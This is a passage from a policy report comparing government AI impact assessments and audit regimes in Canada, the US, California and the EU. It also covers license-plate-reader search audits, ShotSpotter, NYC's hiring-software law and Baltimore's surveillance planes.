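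Suppose a department's new system scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department has earned 62 points for its precautions, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and it moves down to Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the launch. Rewarding precautions makes sense, since they include audit trails and ways to appeal, but near the boundary it lets a department avoid the requirement for a human decision by doing well on other things.

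Departments can also get a lower risk score by knowing less, because the form requires them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If a vendor won't explain how its model works, for example, the department may get a lower score than one that found out and had to give a higher-risk answer.

Published results show how light the duties can be. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list no required staff training and no special approval for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work. Under the 2023 text, only Level I has no training requirement, so the tool must have scored 25 percent or less. On the current form, that would be at most 42 of the 169 points. A low score may be right, but software that organises a queue can still affect how long people wait for their money.

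A department completes the form when it starts designing a system and again before launch, to check that the system it built matches the one it planned. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

This design avoids one problem in Seattle, where the council compared each expansion with the last approved version. Each new Canadian assessment scores the whole system, so small additions add up in the score. But the duties change only when the score moves the system to another level. A system with 45 risk points is at Level II and could gain another 39 points and stay there. The department also decides whether a change is big enough to count as a change of function or scope.

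Canada has improved public access to assessment results. In the third review of the directive, staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments release their assessments before putting a system into use, and the 2023 version requires this. The government's online portal includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, a travel app.

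The number of assessments on the portal doesn't measure how well departments comply. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules leave out systems from before April 2020 and any AI that plays no part in administrative decisions. A department with 50 AI tools and one published assessment might therefore be fully compliant. To check, someone outside the department would need a list of its tools and what each one does.

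### From rights and safety to "high-impact" AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its first binding precautions for federal agencies' use of AI in March 2024. The precautions, set out in memorandum M-24-10 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps many of the old precautions, now for a single category called high-impact AI.

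AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. Human review alone does not remove a system from this category. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the results, train operators, maintain human oversight, collect feedback and offer people a way to appeal.

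The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such tools "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that staff can follow.

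Unlike Canada's form, the American rules have a sanction. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the required practices for high-impact AI, and had to stop using any system that did not comply. An agency can avoid the sanction by running the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, or by deciding that it is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if complying would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

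M-25-21 also requires reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a change in a system's context, scope or purpose as well as in its software. On paper, this would cover a traffic tool that detectives start using. But the change must be large enough to make the earlier assessment misleading, so a series of small updates could still go without reassessment.

The memorandum does not cover software that follows only rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, and the Home Office describes its immigration tool as untrained, so neither would need an assessment under the American rules.

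### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by the immigration enforcement agency ICE, is the clearest case of a tool in use before its assessment was finished. The app lets officers photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints, compare them with government records and see possible matches. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025. Eight months later, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress. Under potential impacts, DHS wrote that the assessment would identify them.

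OMB's deadline was more than two months away, so ICE could argue that it had time to finish the paperwork. But M-25-21 also required agencies to complete an assessment before deploying a high-impact system. Officers had been using the app on people for most of a year before ICE's assessment could identify a risk. ICE relied on models owned by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the Department of Homeland Security, and had not tested them itself.

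EPIC (2025), a privacy group, complained in a coalition letter that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. The January inventory at least let the public see the gaps. Without the inventory, outsiders would have known about the app from leaked emails and news reports, but not that its safeguards were unfinished.

### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

Inventories are useful only if agencies fill them in properly. GAO, Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. The number of AI uses that agencies disclosed rose by nearly 70 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came from better reporting. For example, NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began listing research projects.

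The share of uses subject to the strictest precautions fell from about 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025. OMB presumes that certain uses, such as many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but agencies can overrule the presumption and did so for 110 uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that Homeland Security had exempted 46 active uses this way by January, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

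One of the 46 was ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool. The department's reason was that the tool only produced addresses in a standard format, and that these were not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true of the decision to deport someone, but the decision about which home to visit is different, and it may be the important one for the person who lives there.

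Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an "extremely narrow" definition. Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it could be hard to tell whether a system met that definition, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process.

As the deadline passed in April, agencies took several routes to compliance. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did:

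| Agency | What changed |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact |
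| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice and three others | Posted no update |

Some of the reclassifications seem reasonable. An office assistant like Copilot is the principal basis for few decisions when an agency first adopts it. But staff decide what to ask it, and its use can spread from tidying emails to summarising case files without the agency buying or announcing anything. An assessment of the product can reveal little about uses that staff have not yet thought of. By 2025, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

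Agencies seldom needed waivers, since an agency that can change a tool's classification has little reason to ask for an exception. The Energy Department had one of the few waivers, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed that tool as not high-impact.

Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. The update filled in most of the missing sections, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found some odd changes. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its description of the app's safeguards. ICE moved a license plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where most requirements do not apply. It also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in progress".

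In the update, however, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and published details of its safeguards. It also disclosed that ICE had been using translation software in immigration interviews since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed the software as not yet deployed.

### California's empty inventory

California law already uses a test close to Friedler's. A 2023 statute requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies use or plan to use. It covers software that only assists a decision with a significant effect, and it explicitly mentions scores. In January 2025, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported that 198 of 204 agencies had responded to the first inventory and that none had such a system.

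Reporters at CalMatters (2025) quickly found reasons to doubt this. California's prisons had long used COMPAS, a program that scores people's needs and risk of reoffending. In late 2020 the state's employment department had paused benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software gave claimants fraud scores. About 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, said that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. Even when his department knew about a contract, it did not know whether or how the agency was using the software. The employment department refused to say whether it still used the fraud scores, arguing that the information could help criminals.

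CalMatters also noticed that legislative staff had estimated the cost of a bill requiring agencies to assess similar systems at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the state had no such systems, there would have been little to assess. Porat said he couldn't fully explain the difference and suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. The estimates point to a real objection, that assessing every system well could be very expensive, and they also gave agencies a motive to find that they had nothing to assess.

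The second inventory, in June 2026, listed six systems in use: COMPAS, two other prison and parole tools, two programs that look for cheating by university students, and a Thomson Reuters fraud tool. The statute's definition was the same. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the technology department attributed the change to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies.

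For those checks, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes interviews with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, but not with those that had reported none. Such interviews can confirm or remove an entry, but they can't find a missing one. Six agencies withdrew seven systems. Most of these withdrawals look like sensible corrections, since a cybersecurity tool, for example, doesn't decide who receives a benefit. The California Science Center withdrew its video system because the AI features were off and it had no plans to turn them on. If it does turn them on, the first sign might be the next annual survey.

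The public learned something useful even from this short list. The state's prison risk score runs from 1 to 5, and anyone who scores 5 is barred from two programs that help people return to the community. The corrections department can't change an automated score, and a person who thinks it is wrong must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The software's output is therefore more than advice, and a lawyer or legislator can now read that in a state document.

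The inventory has wide gaps. The law does not apply to the courts or to local governments, so it does not cover California's city police. State officials also refused to give CalMatters a separate list of high-risk uses of generative AI, citing security grounds.

### Europe's postponed assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires public bodies, and companies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets benefits, evaluating evidence for the police and examining asylum claims. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt from the assessment.

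The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to a national regulator but does not need its approval. The body must update any information that goes out of date.

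The company that makes a system usually decides first whether it is high-risk. A system on the Act's list can avoid this classification if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment, and does not profile people. A vendor might claim this exception for software that puts case files in order, and a public body that relied on the vendor's view would not do an impact assessment.

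Police forces must do the assessment too, and cannot use live face recognition in public places without one. The main exception is that, while most public bodies must put a summary of their findings in a public database, entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see and don't have to include the summary. A general summary of a system's risks would rarely reveal an investigation, although secrecy may protect one.

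Article 27 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to amend the Act, as Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reported. The changes delay the main duties for high-risk systems. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) points to industry pressure and to fears that official guidance would not be ready in time. The EU's member governments then approved the changes, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start no later than December 2, 2027, for uses on the list. There is no record by which to judge the Article 27 duty until it applies.

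### Who decides, and who can check

| Scheme | Who decides whether a system is covered | Can the result stop the system? | Do later changes reopen it? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The department | At Levels III and IV, if the deputy head or Treasury Board refuses approval | Yes, if functions or scope change | The completed assessment |
| United States | The agency, with written reasons for exempting a listed use | Yes, unless the agency waives a requirement | Yes, after a "significant modification" | An inventory entry, not necessarily the assessment |
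| California | The agency | No | Only through the yearly survey | A yearly inventory |
| European Union | Usually the maker first, then the public body | Not by itself | Yes, if the information goes out of date | A summary, except for policing, migration and borders |

Canada's rules are strongest on disclosure and the United States' rules on stopping a system, but both rely on agencies to judge which of their own systems are covered. Under California's broad definition, agencies reported no systems in the first year and six in the second. This suggests that rewording "high-impact" would not be enough to fix the US federal rules unless someone outside the agency also checked its answers.

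An auditor could do that without reviewing every system, by picking a random sample of the tools that agencies had classed as low-risk, watching staff use them, and publishing how many belonged in a higher category. On the same visit, the auditor could check whether a tool had gained functions since its last assessment. Homeland Security's deleted entries suggest that agencies should also have to leave the old safeguards on the page and explain the change when they lower a system's category, which would take less work than an audit.

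### Systems that agencies changed or dropped

The best evidence that these schemes can stop AI uses comes from the American deadline. The Labor Department and NASA both said they had halted or removed AI uses that did not meet the requirements. Neither agency named the systems, so it is unclear whether they were important or still in use. The four systems that Veterans Affairs retired or moved back left the deployed category at about the time the rules began to apply, so the deadline is a likely cause.

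This evidence shows more about the deadline than about the assessments. An agency may drop a tool because an assessment found it harmful, or because the paperwork was not worth finishing. Dropping a tool to avoid paperwork can still protect people from a carelessly designed system, but it can also end a useful one. None of the agencies published an assessment that identified a harm and led the agency to withdraw a system. Courts can give assessments more force, as a British court did in 2020 when it found fault with South Wales Police's assessment of face recognition.

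In October 2025, one state university campus in California stopped developing a chatbot for screening job applications. The university gave no reason in the inventory and listed human review as the only safeguard.

The most important change may have been ICE's retirement of its "Hurricane Score", software that rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019 and retired it between the January and July inventories, a period that included the deadline, but did not say why. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped in the way ICE intended. If an assessment did end its use, that assessment came about seven years after ICE began scoring people.

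## What audit mandates have achieved

An impact assessment is largely a forecast by the agency that wants a system, while an audit checks what happened afterwards. Laws and policies use the word "audit" for at least four different exercises.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Policies, annual reports and their deadlines | Whether anyone follows the policies |
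| Usage logs | A complete record of who used the tool and why, plus case files to check it against | Whether the permitted uses are wise |
| Technical performance | A sample of the software's outputs and an independent record of the truth | Whether officials acted fairly on correct outputs |
| Effects on people | Outcomes for the people affected and for similar people who were not | Which individual decisions were wrong |

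A police department could pass the first two kinds of audit even if its plate readers misread one plate in ten. San Francisco's Controller and New York's police inspector general mostly checked paperwork. Mandates for plate readers usually call for the second kind of audit and have produced the longest official record.

### What a search log can prove

When an officer searches a plate database, the system typically records the account, the agency, the time, the plate or vehicle description, and how many camera networks the search covered. The officer then types a reason and sometimes a case number. These two fields are the main evidence of whether the search was proper, even though they come from the officer whose search is under review.

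An auditor who scans officers' stated reasons for searches for forbidden words will flag some proper searches and miss some improper ones. In Berkeley, California, five searches containing "DHS" looked like work for the Department of Homeland Security, but the letters stood for the police in Desert Hot Springs. Missed searches are harder to notice, since an officer who looks up a former partner can type "investigation" as the reason.

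Checking the case number against the department's files is a stronger test, because the auditor can see whether the plate is connected to the case. Another is to look for patterns that do not depend on the officer's honesty, such as one person searching the same plate every few days. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would require a case number for every search and automatically review all searches for "abnormal activity". Until then the review was optional, and about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers used it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer can still enter the number of an unrelated case, so requiring a case number helps most where someone checks the search against the case file.

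Opening files takes time, so auditors usually work from samples. Suppose a department runs 10,000 searches a month, 20 of them improper, and an auditor checks 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one improper search is about 18 percent. With a sample of 1,000, it is about 88 percent. Checking 100 searches every month for a year raises it to about 91 percent. A single small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there were no improper searches, but small audits can be worthwhile if they are repeated regularly.

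### California in 2020

A California law in force since 2016 requires police who use license plate readers to carry out periodic audits, but it doesn't set a frequency or require the audits to cover officers' searches. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs, and found that none of the four agencies had audited its users' searches.

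The reasons were mundane. The sergeant in charge of audits in Fresno did not know about the requirement. Sacramento's own policy called for audits, but the officer who ran the program said that her predecessor had never told her to do them. The Los Angeles department, where 13,000 staff could use the system, once had a dashboard for reviewing searches. Routine software upgrades made it unusable, and administrators then had to ask a contractor's engineer to write a query.

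The logs were also poorly kept. Sacramento's users left both the case number and the reason blank in 66 percent of searches, and some Los Angeles officers typed "investigation" instead of a case number. The state auditors found no internal investigations of plate reader misuse at any of the four agencies since 2016, but this did not reassure them because nobody had been checking for misuse.

The auditors also surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments. Of the 230 that used plate readers, 96 percent said they had a policy for them. But Los Angeles had no policy, and every policy the auditors read in detail was incomplete.

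The State Auditor could recommend changes but not order them. Fresno reported a quarterly check of its access logs by August 2020, according to the State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 12 Responses*. It carried out its first full audit in June 2021, and the State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses* lists Recommendation 14 as fully implemented. The auditors had also asked the legislature to have the state's justice department write a model policy. The State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses* lists a 2021 bill that would have required this, but the bill did not pass.

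### Berkeley's late disclosure

Berkeley's police must audit their plate reader logs twice a year, and the city's surveillance ordinance requires an annual report to the council that includes the results. The first audit covered January to June 2025. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) reprints the audit with a critical letter from the board's chair, Joshua Cayetano.

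A manager in the police department carried out the audit and scored the department's own officers at 100 percent for both authorised access and permitted use. Outside agencies scored 100 percent for access and 99.81 percent for permitted use. The remaining 0.19 percent consisted of three searches that mentioned a federal agency's initials, one with "ICE" and two with "CBP", for Customs and Border Protection. All three came from California agencies searching every network in the state that was open to them.

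The result is hard to judge because the audit gave percentages but not the total number of searches. In a log of a million searches, 0.19 percent would be 1,900. The manager also declined to call any of the searches a violation, on the grounds that nobody could establish one from the reason field alone. That caution is fair, but it applies equally to the other 99.81 percent, because a user could enter a permitted reason for a prohibited search.

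The police still acted on the finding. They turned off the statewide search feature and cut off every agency outside the nine Bay Area counties and Sacramento County. They also adopted a rule suspending any agency that gives a suspicious reason for a search until it explains itself in writing. The audit reported that no search since then had mentioned a federal immigration agency. Narrower access probably explains part of this. But Flock now also blocks searches containing certain words related to immigration enforcement, and an officer whose search is blocked learns which words to avoid.

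Cayetano objected to the timing. As he understood it, the police had identified the noncompliant use in July 2025, before they asked the council to approve a contract with Flock for another set of cameras. Their written submission for the July 22 meeting cited state law and Flock's terms as protections against immigration searches. The police did not mention the finding in that submission or at the hearing, even though the board had raised data security problems in other cities. The audit reached the council's agenda in November. Cayetano called the police "less than forthcoming," urged a shorter deadline for reporting possible breaches, and wanted the police to name the agencies responsible.

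This was the chair's own letter, and the board had not voted on it. The council was deciding whether to buy more from the same company, so an unresolved finding about that company's data sharing was relevant, although the police could answer that in July they had only some suspicious words in a log. Berkeley's ordinance required the police to report audit results once a year, so they could complete the audit properly and still leave the council uninformed when it voted.

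### Illinois in 2025

The Texas officer's nationwide search for a woman who had had an abortion prompted the Illinois audit. A 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing license plate data to enforce immigration law or other states' abortion laws. Alexi Giannoulias, the elected secretary of state, had backed the law, and his office handles policy on plate readers. In June 2025 his office reported that the system in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had received 262 immigration-related searches between mid-January and the end of April. The office also found that 46 out-of-state agencies had made searches that broke Illinois law, according to Capitol News Illinois.

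The office then audited Flock, and in August Giannoulias announced that the company had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reports that he ordered that access shut off. About a week later, his office found that police in Forest Park, another suburb, had shared data with the same agency, Citizen Newspaper Group reported.

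According to Capitol Fax (2025), Giannoulias did not say that the border agency had been looking for immigrants. His main finding was about who had access, which an auditor can establish from fields the software fills in, without relying on what an officer typed.

Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies nationwide. Its chief executive admitted that it had not created separate permissions for federal users, but the company denied breaking the law. Andrew Adams noted in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (2025) that the statute sets no specific penalty. Evanston switched off its cameras and began to cancel its contract, while Springfield decided to stay with Flock, according to the Illinois Times.

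### Later police audits

Audits in 2026 have found misuse of licence-plate data by both unauthorised outsiders and officers pursuing private interests. In June, San Francisco's police disclosed that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched their plate data 299 times in a year. California law bars sharing such data outside the state. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) describes this as at least the second such breach, after out-of-state agencies gained access 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. The police chief said that immigration agencies had not searched the data directly. American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026) says that a September police report in Chico, a smaller California city, confirmed that federal immigration authorities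 had used the city's plate readers as recently as that summer.

Audits in Georgia have led to police officers and sheriff's employees losing their jobs. Fayetteville fired three officers in July after an internal audit raised concerns, according to WSB-TV's *3 more metro Atlanta police officers fired, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026). WSB-TV's *2 metro Atlanta officers off the force after Flock Safety audit* (2026) reports that two officers left another Atlanta-area department after an audit that also led to criminal investigations. The Gainesville Times' *New records reveal more about 7 Hall sheriff’s employees who left* describes how seven Hall County sheriff's employees resigned under pressure or lost their jobs during an agency-wide audit. The sheriff blamed both his own profession and Flock Safety, arguing that a company with "Safety" in its name should build protections into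 its products, according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired* (2026).

Other audits have found nothing wrong. Kalamazoo, Michigan, made monthly license plate reader audits compulsory in summer 2026, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo Public Safety Reports Results of License Plate Reader Audit* (2026). Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026) reported that officers reviewed every flagged search from October and judged all of them within policy. The review covered only flagged searches, so its result depends on the criteria for flagging them.

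Log audits are poorly suited to catching function creep, because the auditor compares each search with the existing policy, which may be as broad as San Diego's was. An auditor could still report how the mix of reasons for searches has changed since the council approved the tool. Elected officials could then decide whether they meant to allow the change.

### Chicago's gunshot detectors

In 2021, Chicago's inspector general examined what the police got from ShotSpotter, a tool they were using as intended. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire and dispatch officers to the location. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 that the company had classed as probable gunshots. Officers reported evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of these alerts, or about 9 percent.

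The inspector general measured what officers found, not whether the microphones had correctly detected gunfire. Officers may find nothing after a real shooting if the gunman drove off before they arrived and left no casings or witnesses. To tell a false alarm from a real shot that left no evidence, an auditor would need an independent record of gunfire, such as test shots at known times and places. The company claimed 97 percent accuracy, and both its figure and the inspector general's could be accurate counts of different things. The company's figure relied on police customers reporting its mistakes, but officers who find an empty street often can't know whether the alert was a mistake.

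In the same report, the inspector general linked the alerts to 1,056 stops, though poor records made it hard to match alerts with what officers did next. Some officers had cited the number of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting someone down. The software had been bought to locate individual shots, but these officers were using its past alerts to help decide whom to treat as suspicious. A log audit would not have revealed this, because nobody had misused an account.

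After the audit, the police continued to defend the system and the city kept its $33 million contract, which it had already extended to 2023. While running for mayor in 2023, Brandon Johnson promised to remove the system. He announced in February 2024 that he would not renew the contract and had the system switched off that September, although most of the city council wanted to keep it. Opponents could cite the inspector general's figures as official support for their argument. But the contract ended three years after the audit, and only after a mayor who opposed it took office, so the audit at most contributed to its end.

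### New York City's law on hiring software

The best evidence on what happens when a law simply orders audits comes from outside government. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, mainly covers private employers and employment agencies. If an employer uses software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote, it must have an independent auditor test the software for bias each year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and notify applicants.

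The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects that group by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might be exposing itself to a discrimination lawsuit.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the other employers may not have been breaking the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the definition and doesn't have to publish anything if it concludes that it doesn't. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that uses no such software from one that ignores the law.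 The researchers call this "null compliance". A similar situation arose with California's first inventory of high-risk systems, in which no agency reported having any.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the enforcement. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. Applicants rarely know that software has screened them, so few can be expected to complain. Complaining was also difficult, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

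Audit mandates could work better for public agencies than for employers, because agencies have to answer records requests and councils can call their managers to a hearing. But a mandate would have the same problem if agencies decided which of their systems it covered and the enforcer waited for complaints. The gap between one case and 17 suggests that an enforcer needs staff who know what to look for.

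### Independence, access and power

The organizations with the most complete data are often the least independent. A police department can open its own case files, and Flock can see searches across all its customers, while an outside campaigner may have only a redacted spreadsheet.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Can it publish? | Can it compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police department | Low | Logs and case files | Yes, but it usually controls when | Yes, over its own officers and data sharing |
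| Vendor | Low, since it sells the tool | Logs of all its customers | Yes, but it may prefer not to | It can block searches and accounts |
| Auditor hired under Local Law 144 | Limited, since the client pays | What the client or vendor supplies | The employer posts a summary | No |
| City inspector general | High | City records, by law | Yes | No, it recommends |
| California's State Auditor | High | Agency records, by law | Yes | No, it recommends |
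| Illinois secretary of state | Separate from the police, but he championed the law | Enough to see who had access to plate data | Yes | He ordered access shut off, but the law has no specific penalty |
| Residents and campaigners | High, though often opponents | Published or requested logs | Yes | No |

Self-auditing is weak when senior officials are the ones misusing the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) describes a Georgia woman stalked by a former boyfriend who was the police chief of a small town. The roles of user and reviewer can also overlap without bad intent. The State Auditor found that in Fresno and Marin, the people who reviewed searches also used the system.

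Outsiders with poor access are sometimes better at detecting misuse than insiders with good access. A Milwaukee officer resigned after allegedly looking up a romantic partner and that partner's former partner nearly 180 times in two months. The searches came to light when the victims entered their plate numbers on a website that collects published logs from Flock license plate readers, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The department then revoked most officers' access. Unlike auditors, victims know whether the police had a reason to look for them. In Elk Grove, California, a citizen-led audit raised questions about possible out-of-state access, according to CBS News' *Audit raises questions over who is accessing Elk Grove license plate camera*. However, residents can allege a violation more easily than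 they can prove one.

Publishing complete logs would let everyone check them, but it would also reveal whom the police are investigating. The usual compromise is an independent auditor with confidential access. In October 2026, police in Alexandria, Virginia, said state law prevented a traditional outside audit, and they had not decided who would review their license plate reader audits. Belmore (2026) also reports a national survey in which independent audits were the safeguard people most wanted (*Alexandria police still haven’t decided who will review their license plate reader audits*).

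### How many recommendations agencies carry out

Most independent auditors can only make recommendations, so their influence depends on whether agencies act on them. Seattle has unusually good data on this. The Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Status Report on the Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations* (2026) covers 948 recommendations made since 2007 on all subjects. By the end of 2025, city departments had carried out 72 percent of them and another 9 percent were pending. The auditor had stopped tracking the remaining 19 percent.

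Departments can be slow to act on audit recommendations. They completed ten of the 94 that the office tracked during 2025. Seven of the 32 recommendations in an April 2016 audit of police overtime were still open almost ten years later, and the police were waiting for new scheduling software.

Three months after the review of the transport department's traffic cameras was published, the city had completed two of its eight recommendations. That is a reasonable start, but the department's reported process and checklist for keeping the current version of an impact report on the city's website probably addressed one of the easier problems. Agreements with other users of the cameras were still missing in September 2026.

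A completion rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. An agency could complete seven of ten recommendations by updating forms and not act on the three that would restrict what it does. Auditors could show this by reporting separate completion rates for recommendations that change documents and those that change access, data or use.

### Whether audits deter misuse

Supporters argue that an audit can be valuable even if it finds nothing, because officers who expect a check will behave better. According to the California State Auditor, the police chiefs' association held in its guidance that audits help discourage inappropriate use of license plate data. This is reasonable, but the association offered no measurements to support it.

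Random audits are much more likely to catch persistent offenders than officers who misuse the system once. If an auditor checks a random 1 percent of searches against case files, an officer who makes one improper search has a 1 percent chance of being caught, while one who makes 180, as the Milwaukee officer allegedly did, has a chance of about 84 percent. Dismissals like those in Georgia then show colleagues that officers who are caught can lose their jobs.

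The strongest experimental evidence comes from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, which the economist Benjamin Olken studied in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The government told a random group of villages in advance that it would audit their projects, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4 percent to 100 percent. This reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The villages expected auditors from outside, and officials knew that the results would be read out at a public meeting. A police manager who privately reviews colleagues' searches creates much less pressure, so audits of plate-reader searches could have a smaller effect.

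Audits may also change what officers write more than what they do. If officers learn that auditors look for blank fields and forbidden words, they can fill in the fields and choose other words. The log would then show fewer problems whether or not misuse had fallen. Measuring deterrence requires an indicator that officers can't adjust so easily, such as the number of repeated searches for plates that appear in no case file.

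Flock's decision to review all searches automatically would let researchers measure whether the review reduces unexplained repeat searches. About two thirds of its police customers had not been using the review and would now get it at the same time. Researchers could compare the change in unexplained repeat searches at those departments with the change at departments that were already using it. They would need the search logs, either from Flock or from enough police departments willing to share their own.

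## What has stopped or reversed an expansion

Most auditors can only recommend that an agency give up a tool or use it less. Courts, councils, state legislatures and police chiefs have made the actual decisions, and sometimes so have departments that no longer wanted to pay for a tool. Some of these decisions took years, and several tools later came back into use.

### Baltimore's surveillance planes

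In 2016 Baltimore's police, without telling the public, hired an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to photograph the city from planes. News reports revealed the flights that August, several months after they began, and a public outcry ended them. In December 2019 the police commissioner announced that the planes would return for a six-month pilot, funded by a private foundation, Arnold Ventures.

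The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes how the system worked. The cameras took a picture every second and covered about 90 percent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel. After a shooting or armed robbery, analysts could track people from the scene, forwards and backwards in time, to see where they had been and whom they met. The contract also let the company connect its software to the police's street cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors, which could help analysts identify them.

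Community advocates sued in April 2020 under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. A district judge refused to stop the flights, reasoning that the dots were anonymous and that police could follow only short trips because the planes did not fly at night. The judge also thought the advocates were wrongly treating separate surveillance tools as one.

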